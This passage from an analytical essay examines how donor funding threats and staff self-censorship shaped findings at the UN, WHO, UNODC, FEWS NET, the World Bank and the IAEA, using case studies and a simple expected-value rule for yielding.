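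The next annual report, issued in 2017 under Ban's successor António Guterres, listed the coalition again. The list now had two parts, with list A for parties that had taken no steps to protect children and list B for parties that had. In the 2018 version, the coalition was on list B for killing and maiming children, and Yemen's government forces were also on list B (United Nations, 2019). The Houthis were on list A, along with al-Qaida and some militias that supported the government. The lists were divided by conduct, but in Yemen the division also gave the governments much of the separation they had wanted. Guterres removed the coalition in 2020, citing a sustained fall in casualties from its air strikes, although the UN still attributed more than 200 child casualties to it for 2019. Nobody has shown that money influenced these later decisions.

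### WHO on cocaine and on sugar

Two threats against WHO, eight years apart, had different outcomes. In March 1995 WHO and a UN crime research institute issued a press package about their global study of cocaine use. According to the Transnational Institute's *The WHO cocaine project*, the study concluded that alcohol and tobacco caused greater health problems than cocaine did, and that occasional users of small amounts rarely had trouble with it. The package also said that chewing coca leaves did no noticeable harm.

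At the World Health Assembly in May 1995, Neil Boyer, an American delegate, complained that a package on a cocaine study seemed to make a case for the drug's positive uses. He said that if WHO's work on drugs did not reinforce "proven drug control approaches", "funds for the relevant programmes should be curtailed". He asked WHO to dissociate itself from the study's conclusions (World Health Organization, *Summary Records and Reports of Committees*, 1995).

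Dr Piel, an official from the Director-General's office, replied that the study was an important and objective analysis, but that WHO did not intend to publish it "as such" because the wording could lead to misunderstanding. This is an odd reason for shelving a study, since an editor can fix wording. Boyer also argued that the study fell below WHO's research standards and asked for a review by recognised experts, which would have been a fair test. Piel said WHO was considering a review, but WHO never published the study's results. The Transnational Institute, a research and campaigning group in Amsterdam, later put part of the study on its website.

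The record of the exchange contains no vote, only one delegate's demand and an official's answer, although the institute writes that an Assembly decision "banned" publication. The staff therefore gave way to one government, not to the members using their formal power over WHO. The record does not show whether WHO had decided to drop the study before Boyer spoke.

In 2003 the Sugar Association, which represents American growers and refiners, wrote to WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, that it would use every means to expose a report on diet and chronic disease. According to CBS News, which quoted the letter, this included asking Congress to challenge the country's "$406 million contribution to the WHO". WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had asked 30 experts from 20 countries to review the evidence, and after two years they had recommended that sugar make up no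 more than 10% of a person's energy intake. People inside WHO called the threat tantamount to blackmail and worse than anything the tobacco lobby had tried, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Sugar industry threatens to scupper WHO* (2003).

WHO launched the report on schedule on 23 April with the 10% limit intact. Hagmann (2003), in *Nutritionists unimpressed by sugar lobby's outcry*, quotes Pekka Puska, the WHO director responsible, as saying that staff had considered all comments on a public draft and saw no need to change the advice. The article appeared in WHO's own journal, which had an interest in making WHO look firm, but the published report supports the article's account.

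Several things made this threat easier to resist. The Sugar Association gave WHO no money that it could withdraw, so it first had to persuade Congress. Its scientific case was also weak, because it cited the American Institute of Medicine in support of a 25% limit and the institute's president wrote to the US health secretary that this reading was incorrect. The draft was already public, so any retreat would have been obvious. The 10% limit was also not new, since WHO's experts had chosen the same figure in 1990.

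The American government pursued its own objections by other means. *US government rejects WHO's attempts to improve diet* (Dyer, January 2004) reported on a leaked letter in which a US health official gave Brundtland's successor the official American response, which rejected a link between junk food and obesity. WHO was then turning the report into a global strategy that needed its members' approval, and the United States won more time to lobby against it. The experts' finding stood, but the strategy that members adopted in May 2004 advised people to limit sugar without including the experts' figure.

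### The UN drugs office and needle exchange

Needle exchange programmes give people who inject drugs clean needles in return for used ones, which reduces the spread of HIV. They are the standard example of harm reduction, which aims to make drug use less dangerous for people who have not stopped. The George W. Bush administration opposed them, but the UN Office on Drugs and Crime had been moving towards supporting them. In January 2004 its head, Antonio Maria Costa, reported to member states that a package of measures including clean needles was effective against HIV, and he repeated this at an AIDS conference in July.

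On 10 November Costa met Robert Charles, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for drug policy. The Transnational Institute's *The United Nations and Harm Reduction* (2005) states that the United States, the office's biggest donor, threatened to cut its funding unless the office stopped supporting harm reduction. The next day Costa wrote to Charles that the office would "neither endorse needle exchange as a solution for drug abuse" nor support public statements advocating it. IDPC's *"Dear Bobby" UNODC letter on harm reduction* (2004) reproduces another passage, in which Costa promised a review of all the office's statements, "both printed and electronic".

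The letter is firm evidence, but the claim of a threat relies on the account of the institute, which campaigns for harm reduction. None of the passages it quotes from the letter mentions money. They include thanks to Charles for acknowledging the office's efforts, which suggests that someone had been monitoring those efforts.

In his letter to the donor, Costa promised not to endorse needle exchange as a solution for drug abuse. Few people made that claim, since supporters recommend needle exchange for preventing HIV. But he also declared that rooms where people can inject drugs under supervision ran counter to the UN drug treaties. This contradicted a confidential 2002 memorandum in which his office's own lawyers had advised that it would be hard to argue that such rooms broke the treaties.

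Human Rights Watch (2005) reported that the office had also suspended a programme in Southeast Asia that approached HIV among drug users through public health and human rights, and that staff had been told to avoid mentioning harm reduction.

The promise lasted about four months. In late February 2005 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* attacked the American position in editorials, and on 1 March more than 200 organisations published an open letter to the delegates of the UN's drugs commission. When the commission met that month, Costa told it that needle exchange was appropriate as part of a comprehensive strategy, as The Advocate (2005) reported. This was the kind of public statement he had told Charles the office would not support. Publicity probably explains the reversal, since the American government had not changed its view. Other donors and the rest of the UN system favoured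 needle exchange, so once the letter was public, keeping the promise also risked damaging the office's relations with them.

### FEWS NET, a monitor with a single donor

The US government created the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in the 1980s and funds it entirely. Although it is not an international body, it is a useful extreme case of donor dependence because aid agencies around the world treat it as an independent source of forecasts.

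On 23 December 2024, FEWS NET warned that famine was imminent in northern Gaza under what it called a near-total Israeli blockade. Knickmeyer (2024) reports in *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* that, over the next few days, the US ambassador to Israel, Jacob Lew, called the warning inaccurate and irresponsible. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which funded FEWS NET, asked it to retract the alert, and it did.

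USAID had a reason to object, because nobody knew how many people were left in the area. The ambassador said that the alert relied on outdated figures, and USAID said that FEWS NET had ignored "discrepancies" it raised before publication. FEWS NET maintained that its assessment held even if only 10,000 people remained, instead of the 65,000 to 75,000 in dispute. This is partly because the death rate that marks a famine is two a day for every 10,000 people, which means 2 deaths a day in a population of 10,000 and 15 in one of 75,000, and FEWS NET had forecast between 2 and 15. Uncertainty about the population therefore affected the number of deaths much more than the classification. USAID still had a point, because the few trucks getting through would have fed 10,000 people far better than 75,000.

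A revised alert that explained the uncertainty better would have answered the objection, and withdrawing the warning went well beyond that. Knickmeyer reports a request but no threat to cut funds, though an organisation with one donor hardly needs an explicit threat to see that its funding is at risk.

Giving in did not protect FEWS NET. Five weeks later, it went offline when the new Trump administration froze foreign aid in general (Chase-Lubitz, 2025, *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze*), a decision unrelated to Gaza.

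FEWS NET became harder to predict after it reopened. On 22 August 2025 it published *Famine is now occurring in northern Gaza* (2025), although it still depended on American money. The US ambassador to Israel denounced a UN-backed report that reached the same conclusion that day, but JNS (2025) pointed out that FEWS NET, the State Department's own network, attracted much less attention. FEWS NET had reached its classification jointly with the UN-backed partnership, and an outside committee had reviewed it. An official who wanted to withdraw the classification would have had to contradict all of them, which was not the case in December 2024.

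The U.S.-funded famine monitor FEWS NET has not reported on Gaza since the autumn of 2025, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). In August 2026 it also left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of a regular briefing, after the United States cut aid to all three. The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and "policy priorities", and promised that reporting on the three would resume in September. If a donor can decide which countries a monitor covers, it has little need to dispute the monitor's findings there.

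### A rule for giving in

When a donor threatens to withdraw money over a finding, the head of the body has to weigh the risk of losing that money against the good that publishing would do. A simple rule is to yield when *p* × *L* is greater than *V*, where *p* is the chance that the donor carries out the threat, *L* is the money the body would lose, and *V* is the value of publishing. The head can estimate *V* in dollars by asking how much of the budget it would be worth giving up to publish the finding.

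Body A, the invented organisation with three donors, gets $35 million a year from its second-largest donor. Suppose this donor is the state with the mercury-leaking smelter, and the head of Body A values naming the smelter at $10 million. The two losses are equal when *p* is 10 ÷ 35, or about 29%. The head should publish if *p* is lower and give in if it is higher. The table shows some variations.

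| Situation | Expected loss from publishing | Value lost by yielding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance that the donor leaves | 0.20 × $35m = $7m | $10m | Publish |
| 40% chance that the donor leaves | 0.40 × $35m = $14m | $10m | Yield |
| 40% chance, but other donors would replace half the money | 0.40 × $17.5m = $7m | $10m | Publish |
| 40% chance if the body publishes, 15% even if it yields | 0.25 × $35m = $8.75m | $10m | Publish |
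| 20% chance, and the donor only wants its name removed | 0.20 × $35m = $7m | $4m | Yield |

In the fourth row, the donor might leave regardless of what the body does. The body should count only the extra risk that publishing adds, which agency heads can easily forget during a dispute. FEWS NET withdrew its alert and still lost its funding for months.

The last row resembles the Yemen case. A threat too weak to suppress a whole report may still get one name removed, because the body gives up less by removing it. The head has to judge honestly how much of the report's value depends on the name. If the name is worth $8 million of the $10 million, the body should publish the full report. Ban kept every casualty figure and could reasonably have felt that he had saved most of the report, but the coalition had protested about the list.

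The rule's weak point is that the head has to guess *p*, which the donor has reason to exaggerate. A donor loses nothing by bluffing in private. The Sugar Association's threat was easier to assess because it plainly depended on Congress. Ban faced protests from at least six governments, several of them wealthy, which made the possible loss both larger and harder to estimate.

Yielding can become the more expensive choice if it invites further threats. In the second row, yielding costs $10 million and standing firm costs $14 million. Suppose that each time Body A yields, there is a 50% chance that another member hears about it and makes the same threat over a finding of equal value. If Body A keeps yielding, it expects to lose $10 million now, $5 million from the next threat, $2.5 million from the one after, and so on, for a total of $20 million. Standing firm is then cheaper, provided that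 doing so once would end the threats. In general, yielding costs 10 ÷ (1 − *q*) million dollars, where *q* is the chance that it provokes another threat, so it costs more than standing firm once *q* exceeds about 29%. This matches the earlier percentage only by coincidence.

This holds only if standing firm deters threats. If members would make threats at the same rate whatever Body A did, both losses would grow in proportion and yielding would still do less harm. It also depends on other members finding out, so a head who gives in does less damage to the body's future by keeping it secret. By that reasoning Ban's openness did harm, because he told every government that threats could work. But he also embarrassed the governments concerned and made the report's figures famous, which might deter the next threat. Nobody can say which effect was larger.

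Ban was in his last year in office, so his successor would face any later threats that his decision encouraged. A head with one year left who counts only that year's losses is applying the single-threat rule, and will yield more readily than the body's long-term interest justifies.

### Whose money is at risk

The rule assumes that one person is responsible for both the finding and the money, but these usually belong to different programmes. Suppose only $2 million of the smelter state's $35 million pays for Body A's river scientists, and the rest pays for clean-water projects in villages. If the state threatens to stop funding the scientists, Body A can lose at most $2 million, so it should publish even if the threat is certain to be carried out. If the state threatens the water projects instead, Body A should yield once the chance of losing the money passes 30%. A donor therefore gains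 most by threatening to cut funding for work unrelated to the finding.

Most of the real threats put at risk money that had little to do with the disputed finding. The Sugar Association threatened the whole American contribution to WHO over one nutrition report. In the dispute over Saudi air strikes, Ban spoke of aid to children in other countries. The exception was Boyer, who in 1995 threatened only the drug programmes and still got what he wanted. WHO may have seen little value in publishing a study that was awkward for its own policy of supporting the drug treaties.

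When a donor threatens another programme's money, the harm from losing it is easier to describe than the harm from dropping the finding. The manager of the water projects can name the villages that will lose their wells, and will probably do so loudly, while the scientists can only say that an unknown number of people will eat contaminated fish for longer than necessary. Most decent leaders would feel inclined to protect the villages, which is partly why such threats work. Ban told reporters that you could not "burn down whole house" over one issue.

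Ban was also the wrong person to weigh the threat, because of the office he held. The Secretary-General both signs the list and is responsible for keeping the UN's aid programmes funded, and Ban mentioned that funding when he explained his decision about the list. An official who decided only whether the evidence met the standard for listing would not have had to consider the loss of funding. Governments could still have complained to Ban, but he would have had to overrule that official to satisfy them.

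## Staying quiet without being threatened

A donor needs to threaten an international body only when the staff fail to anticipate its objections. Staff who expect a finding to cost the body money can leave a name out of the first draft, and the donor may never learn that there was anything to object to. This anticipation softens findings without any phone call or letter for a historian to find.

Self-censorship also makes the known threats a misleading sample of donor pressure. Suppose that over a decade the scientists at Body A, the invented organisation with three donors, make ten findings that would anger its second-largest donor. They foresee the donor's anger in eight cases and word those findings more vaguely. In the other two cases they don't foresee it, and the donor threatens to leave. The head softens one of these findings and keeps the other. An outsider who counts only threats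 will conclude that Body A resists half the pressure on it, when it has softened nine of the ten findings. If the staff had foreseen the donor's anger every time, there would have been no threats and Body A would have looked independent.

Staff can also overestimate the risk of losing a donor. Body A should publish a finding worth $10 million unless the chance of losing this $35 million donor is above about 29%. If the staff privately put the chance at 40% when it is really 10%, they give up $10 million of value to avoid an expected loss of $3.5 million. Because they withheld the finding, they never learn that the donor would probably have complained but kept paying.

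The person drafting a report may have more to fear than the body that publishes it. Daugirdas cites a 2012 estimate by UN inspectors that about 45% of people working for UN organisations were on non-staff contracts, and that about half of those had been with the same organisation for less than five years. Someone whose contract is up for renewal may worry more about displeasing a manager than about losing the donor's money, but what displeases the manager may depend on the donor.

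Internal messages are the best evidence that staff anticipated donors' reactions, because they can record why a text was changed. Drafts show only that it changed. Recordings of meetings let researchers compare what staff said in private with what the body published the same week. An official inquiry can collect all of this material and question the people involved, but it usually starts years later and needs someone with the authority to open the files. None of this helps if a scientist decided informally to leave out a hazard and no record was made.

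### WHO's quiet diplomacy

SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002 and spread to 29 countries and territories. In spring 2003, at about the time the Sugar Association was threatening her, WHO Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland said publicly that China should have been more open from November to March. She asked the Chinese government to "let us in as soon as possible" next time.

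Daugirdas calls this a fairly mild reproach that drew attention because WHO normally raises such matters in private. Brundtland was also in her last months in the job, as Ban Ki-moon was when he talked about the Saudi-led coalition. China became more open that April, when it dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing and admitted to many more cases. An army doctor had by then told journalists that the official figures were false, so WHO's criticism was at most one of the reasons.

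After SARS, WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations, the treaty that obliges governments to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. The 2005 version requires the Director-General to report to the World Health Assembly on how well the treaty is working. Many governments have complied badly, and these reports were an obvious opportunity to name them. According to Daugirdas, successive Directors-General have instead presented compliance figures without identifying any country, and WHO keeps its analysis of alleged violations on a website closed to the public.

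Daugirdas suggests that WHO's dependence on voluntary money may help to explain its rule against naming any government. That is plausible, since the rule protects the largest donors without looking partial. But WHO could have protected its donors while still naming the poorer governments whose compliance was weak, and it did not. The rule suits a body that wants something from every government, rich or poor.

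*The World Health Organization* (2021), written by the staff of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19, describes the same habit. It contrasts Brundtland's statement with WHO's conduct over cholera in Ethiopia and suspected Ebola in Tanzania, where it says WHO worked hard but discreetly and made no public response. This is not quite fair to WHO in the case of Tanzania, because in September 2019 WHO published a notice complaining that the government had not shared its test results. Ethiopia is the more useful example, because WHO was discreet even though the country contributes only a tiny part of its income.

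### Praise and complaint in January 2020

WHO learned on 31 December 2019 of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. It asked China for information the next day and alerted all governments on 5 January. Through the rest of January it publicly praised China's speed and openness and thanked it for sharing the virus's genome "immediately".

WHO officials spoke differently in private, according to recordings of internal meetings that the Associated Press obtained and described in *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). A Chinese government laboratory had decoded the genome by 2 January, and two more had by 5 January, but the National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish without permission. China released the sequence on 12 January, the day after a scientist in Shanghai, Zhang Yongzhen, had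 put it online without waiting for the authorities. China then took at least two more weeks to give WHO detailed patient data.

Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, complained at one meeting that officials were "giving it to us 15 minutes before it appears" on state television. Michael Ryan, the head of emergencies, wanted to "shift gears" and press harder, and worried about "a lot of finger-pointing at WHO" if things went wrong. Yet at the end of January the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, returned from Beijing and said the world owed China respect and gratitude.

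The reporters concluded that WHO had known very little itself and had not colluded with China, contrary to President Trump's allegation. They thought WHO had most likely praised China to coax out more data. Another version of the story, quoted in The China Project's *COVID-19* (2020), puts this more firmly, as something the recordings "suggest". No official explicitly gives this reason in either passage, so the motive is the reporters' inference. It is a good inference, because the same officials were discussing how to press China without angering its government or endangering its scientists. WHO's officials declined to answer questions without the recordings or transcripts, which the reporters withheld to protect their sources.

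Whether WHO softened its warnings is harder to judge than whether it flattered China. Before declaring a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, the Director-General must take advice from a committee of outside experts and hear from the affected country. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly, and Tedros did not declare an emergency until 30 January, after it had met again. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in its final report, *COVID-19* (2021), that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The panel had earlier written in its *Second report on progress* (2021) that it was unclear why the committee had not met sooner.

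Those eight days can be explained without timidity. The experts had little information, and the rules allowed no alert short of a full emergency. China held some of the information they lacked. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), another Associated Press investigation, used internal documents to show that senior Chinese officials had privately decided in mid-January that they probably faced a pandemic. The committee would probably not have split if it had seen those documents. WHO did warn governments on 23 January that the risk was very high in China and high everywhere else.

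WHO mentioned that the virus might be spreading between people before China confirmed it on 20 January. The panel's main criticism was that WHO should also have told governments to assume this was happening, since most new respiratory infections spread that way. It blamed the failure on the Regulations and on WHO's habit of waiting for the balance of evidence. Some of the experts its staff interviewed thought that politics could delay a Director-General's decision to declare an emergency, but the panel did not find that this had happened in January 2020.

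The praise is a clearer case of softening. WHO's staff knew that the Chinese government was withholding information about the outbreak, but WHO publicly called the government transparent. A health minister elsewhere who believed this would have taken the low case counts largely at face value. WHO had the evidence to say that it had asked for patient data and not received it, and saying so would have been a useful warning about the size of the risk.

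Some of the later praise was more justified. By February China had shut down Wuhan, and a joint mission of Chinese and WHO experts judged that the measures had cut transmission quickly. That month Tedros said China had bought the world time. The panel agreed that other governments had then wasted that time, calling February 2020 "a lost month".

### What China paid WHO, and what it controlled

The American government explained all this by saying that China had captured WHO, but WHO's accounts make it hard to believe that China used money to do so. Fortune (2020) gives the two countries' total payments for 2018, and The Straits Times' *Financial contributors to the World Health Organisation (WHO)* (2020) ranks donors by the voluntary money they earmarked in 2018–19. The shares of dues come from *U.S. Funding to the World Health Organization (WHO)*, by the Congressional Research Service, whose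 analysts work for the US Congress.

| Paid to WHO | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, 2018 | about $400 million | about $50 million |
| Earmarked voluntary money, 2018–19 | $656 million (1st) | $10 million (44th) |
| Share of assessed contributions, 2020–21 | 22% | 12% |

The United States paid WHO about eight times as much as China in total and 64 times as much in earmarked money. The gap in dues was much smaller, and dues made up most of China's money, according to KENS 5, a Texas television station that checked the figures. WHO expected $960 million in dues for 2020–21 out of a budget of $5.8 billion, so China's 12% came to about $115 million, or 2% of the budget. FlowingData's *Who Funds the World Health Organization* (2020) puts the American share of the previous budget at about 16%.

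If WHO's staff had been protecting its income, they would have favoured the United States, which they knew in January 2020 was a larger donor than China. They could not have known then that Trump would halt American payments in April, accusing WHO of deferring to China, or announce at the end of May that he was cutting ties. WHO was also tactful about the United States. When Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, he said he was alarmed by the level of inaction but named no country. It remains to explain why WHO treated China, the smaller donor, at least as gently.

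Staff might have been thinking of future income. China's share of the dues was rising with its economy, and it had far more room than the United States to increase its voluntary gifts. Five years later it promised WHO an extra $500 million. However, Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reports that China was one of only two states to speak against a planned rise in dues at a meeting of WHO's board. A government that hoped to buy influence might still prefer gifts to dues, because it can withdraw gifts. Nobody mentions money in the published excerpts from the recordings.

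The recordings repeatedly show another kind of need, because WHO had no means of its own to find out who was ill in Wuhan. It cannot force a government to hand over records, and it can send experts into a country only with that country's permission, which often takes long negotiation. On 15 January, its China office reached agreement on a visit to Wuhan, and a small team arrived on 20 January.

Access is harder to replace than money. If one donor stops paying, others can replace part of the loss, or the body can cut a programme and survive, but in January 2020 only the Chinese government could let WHO's experts into a hospital in Wuhan. Losing that access would also have done immediate harm, because cases multiply during a dispute. Even a poor government can withhold access if the outbreak is on its territory.

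If money explained WHO's reticence, WHO would go easy on large donors at all times and on every subject, and would be frank with poor countries. If access explained it, WHO would go easy on any government with an outbreak, particularly early on, when only that government has the data. WHO's discretion in Ethiopia and its warmth towards China fit the access explanation better. Its practice of not naming countries in its reports on the Regulations also fits, because any country could have the next outbreak.

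SARS fits less well. Brundtland still needed China's cooperation in spring 2003, and criticised it anyway. WHO had other sources of data by then, because the disease had spread to Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada, but much of the difference was probably Brundtland herself, who was due to leave in July. Tedros was in the middle of his first term. As PBS explains, a Director-General can serve two five-year terms but has to win re-election to get the second. China has only one vote in that election, but many other governments are friendly to it.

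It is also unclear whether praise worked. WHO's team got into Wuhan, Tedros got a meeting in Beijing, and the joint mission went ahead in February. But the genome came out because Zhang published it, and the patient data were late despite a month of praise. Thanking a government for "immediate" sharing while it is still withholding information gives it little reason to hurry.

According to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*, though, China's representative on WHO's board reacted badly when the panel wrote in January 2021 that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully a year earlier. The panel could tolerate this because it would soon disband and had no need to go back to Wuhan. WHO, however, had scientists there that month, studying the origins of the virus with the government's consent.

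The panel treated money and access as separate problems. It called WHO's financing a major risk to WHO's independence and wanted more of the money to come from dues. Higher dues alone would not have got anyone into Wuhan any sooner. The panel also wanted the World Health Assembly to let WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and enter any country at short notice.

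### China's place in the Doing Business ranking

When the World Bank softened a finding about China in 2017, it did not need permission to enter any country. The finding was in *Doing Business*, its annual ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made life for companies. Although the ranking did not assess a danger, it judged how member states behaved, and governments cared a great deal about their position. The episode is also the best-documented case of anticipation, because the Bank's board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to go through the files. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* that they collected about five million documents, read 80,000 and interviewed more than three dozen present and former staff.

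China stood 78th in the 2017 edition. From May 2017 its officials told the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and others that the ranking undervalued their reforms. The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase, in which member governments would put in more money and their ownership shares would change. Its managers feared that one important member would reduce its commitment, and they knew that China was uneasy about how the Bank would recalculate the shares. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, was running the campaign for the increase with Kim and later told the investigators that the Bank would be in "very deep trouble" if it fell short.

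In October the draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th. Its regulations had improved, but those of similar countries had improved more. On 16 October a manager approved the text for printing. The next day Kim's aides called a meeting and asked the team to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which raised China to 70th. An aide also asked about adding Macao, but the team had no data for it.

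According to Machen and colleagues, Georgieva took over on 18 October and ruled out Hong Kong for political reasons. Somebody then suggested counting only the better of the two cities in China's data, Beijing or Shanghai, instead of the Bank's usual average. This failed because other countries with two cities would have risen too. The head of the research department proposed publishing the real numbers with a long explanation of China's progress.

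A small group instead looked for data points that were open to reasonable dispute and that they could change without affecting other countries. They found three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. One was credit for a Chinese law on secured loans, about which experts disagreed. The changes raised China's score by nearly a point, enough to put it back in 78th place. The Bank published the ranking on 31 October.

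No one in this account threatened to withhold anything. The nearest thing to a threat came when the Bank's own director for China, with Georgieva's approval, asked the Chinese representative on the board how China would react to a fall in its ranking, and was told it would not be pleased. Machen and colleagues add that they do not mean to imply that Chinese officials acted improperly, as they were entitled to complain about their ranking and many governments did the same.

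The instructions inside the Bank were nearly as indirect. Kim told the investigators that his staff might have mistaken his wish to know China's ranking for a wish to improve it. They found no proof that he had ordered any change, and concluded that his aides had probably tried to get the result they believed he wanted. Lower-ranking staff who knew the changes were wrong made them anyway because they thought the order came from the top and feared for their jobs. Some were on short-term contracts and would have lost the right to live in the United States if they were dismissed.

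The evidence for a link to the capital increase is mostly the timing and one remark. The head of research recalled Georgieva thanking him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", and took this to mean he had helped avoid angering China during the negotiations. There are also emails, including one in which Georgieva told him to "wrap this up". Some evidence could not be recovered because the Bank erases employees' mobile phones when the employees leave or get a new phone.

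Georgieva was running the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time the World Bank released the investigation (World Bank, 2021). In a statement the same day, she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role (IMF, 2021). The IMF's board, which represents its member governments, held eight meetings on the matter and questioned her and the lawyers twice each (MercoPress, 2021). It decided that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva had played an improper role, and it expressed full confidence in her (Kurtenbach, 2021).

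The board was deciding whether to keep its managing director, which calls for a different standard of proof from deciding what probably happened. Its verdict also does not affect the Bank's internal review, which had already established in December 2020 that staff had improperly altered China's data. If Georgieva did not bring this about, then other people at the Bank altered the data to please China without being told to.

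The role of money is clearer in the 2020 edition. Saudi Arabia had been unhappy with its results, and it was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on the regulations that *Doing Business* graded. Jordan was first and Saudi Arabia second on a draft list of the most improved countries. Simeon Djankov, one of the ranking's founders, sent an employee to Jordan to check its reforms. When the reforms proved genuine, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score until the country came first.

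Machen and colleagues thought this was probably a reward for Saudi Arabia's importance to the Bank, including its contracts, though Djankov had also publicly predicted that the country would do well. Djankov blamed two senior officials in the Middle East department, who denied it. In the same edition he had the team mark Azerbaijan down, apparently because he distrusted its government, and nobody has suggested that money was involved. The lack of written rules made both changes easy.

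Outsiders had no reason to suspect anything in 2017, because the country's rank had stayed at 78th. Staff did not report the changes until June 2020, after Djankov had left. The World Bank then suspended the ranking, ordered audits and, in September 2021, abolished it, almost four years after the first false edition. Economists have looked for similar favouritism in the statistics of both the Bank and the IMF, but they would be very unlikely to detect three altered data points for one country in one year.

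### The UN human rights office

The UN human rights office often criticises member states, including rich ones, although it relies mainly on voluntary money and reports on its own donors. The evidence above suggests that such a body ought to be the quietest of all. Voluntary contributions provided 63% of the office's $179 million budget in 2019, according to Daugirdas, and still made up more than half of its income in 2025. In June 2018 it condemned the United States, long one of its larger donors, for its treatment of migrant families at the Mexican border, and the American ambassador to the UN attacked it in reply. It has also criticised France when other UN officials pointedly declined to.

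The UN human rights office probably finds it harder than WHO to stay quiet because its job is to criticize. WHO can keep quiet about a government's secrecy and still vaccinate children, and most people will regard its silence as tact. If the High Commissioner for Human Rights said nothing about a massacre, journalists and campaigners would quickly ask why. Many donors also fund the office because they want an outspoken critic, so it could lose their support if it went easy on one of them.

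It also gets its information differently. A health ministry may be the only source of figures on an outbreak, but victims of abuses can talk to investigators, as can their relatives and lawyers. When Myanmar refused entry in 2017, the office's staff interviewed Rohingya refugees who had escaped to Bangladesh and published what they learned. Keeping human rights monitors out makes their work slower and less precise, but it usually also makes the government look guilty.

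The people in charge have still felt pressure to censor themselves. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, who was High Commissioner during the quarrel with the United States, announced in December 2017 that he would not seek a second term. He wrote that doing so might involve "muting a statement of advocacy" and "bending a knee in supplication". He was worried about votes, but Daugirdas reasonably argues that the same would apply to anything else a High Commissioner asks governments for, including money.

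Frequent criticism is also weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody can count the statements the office decided not to make. Its report on the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where the authorities had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, was nearly one of them. Zeid's successor, Michelle Bachelet, said in September 2021 that the office was finalising its assessment. She was also negotiating a visit to China, which gives the office very little money, and the assessment had not appeared when she went there in May 2022. That summer her staff updated the text and sent it to Beijing for comment. Bachelet published it on 31 August 2022, minutes before her term ended, with the conclusion that China might have committed crimes against humanity.

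## The IAEA: separate accounts for inspection and for other work

The UN human rights office funds its criticism of governments from the same mixture of dues and donations as the rest of its work. The IAEA pays for most of its inspections from dues, which it keeps more separate from donations. Those inspections can embarrass a government or help to justify a war.

### Two pots of money

The agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons, a system called safeguards. About 800 inspectors make almost 3,000 field checks each year (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*). The regular budget, which consists almost entirely of assessed contributions (members' dues), pays for most of this work. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442 million,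 out of €759 million that the agency hopes to spend. Dues therefore cover about 58% of its planned spending, a far larger share than at WHO.

| Work planned for 2026 | Regular budget | Voluntary money needed | Share from regular budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and other verification | €172.4m | €51.3m | 77% |
| Nuclear safety (preventing accidents) | €35.7m | €19.0m | 65% |
| Nuclear security (preventing theft and sabotage) | €7.3m | €43.0m | 15% |
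| Technical cooperation projects | none | €129.1m | 0% |
| Whole agency | €442.1m | €316.8m | 58% |

Technical cooperation, the agency's help with nuclear techniques in medicine, farming and industry, draws mainly on a voluntary fund. Members agree on a yearly target for the fund, which is €98 million for 2027 (G77, 2026). The G77, the group of developing countries at the UN, has long complained that inspection gets more reliable money than the help its members want, and it asks for a regular budget that treats the two as equally important.

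The separation is incomplete because the agency still has to raise nearly a quarter of the money it wants for inspection, including money for equipment. Since 1977, the United States has run a support programme for safeguards that pays for tools, training and experts. Carlson and Tilemann trace the growth of such payments to the Geneva Group, a club of large, mostly Western contributors that from the 1980s insisted on budgets with no real growth. Governments then paid extra for the programmes they considered vital. The members limited the budgets again for 2026 and 2027, refusing even an adjustment for inflation, which cut €51 million from the proposed budgets.

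Dues also leave the agency dependent on two governments. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the base rate of the largest payer, the United States, at 25%. The US share of the inspection bill is slightly higher, because 32 mostly richer members cover the discounts that some poorer members still receive. Carlson and Tilemann put the combined share of the United States and China at 45%, so China pays about a fifth. Japan is third with just under 7%. American dues are about €110 million a year, or 14% of everything the agency hopes to spend in 2026.

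Both of the big payers have been paying late. At the end of 2024 members owed €48.8 million in dues, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). A year later they owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the year's dues, which the EU (2026) called unprecedented. In June 2026 the agency warned that its cash would last only until mid-August. The EU complained in *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) that more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid that year's dues.

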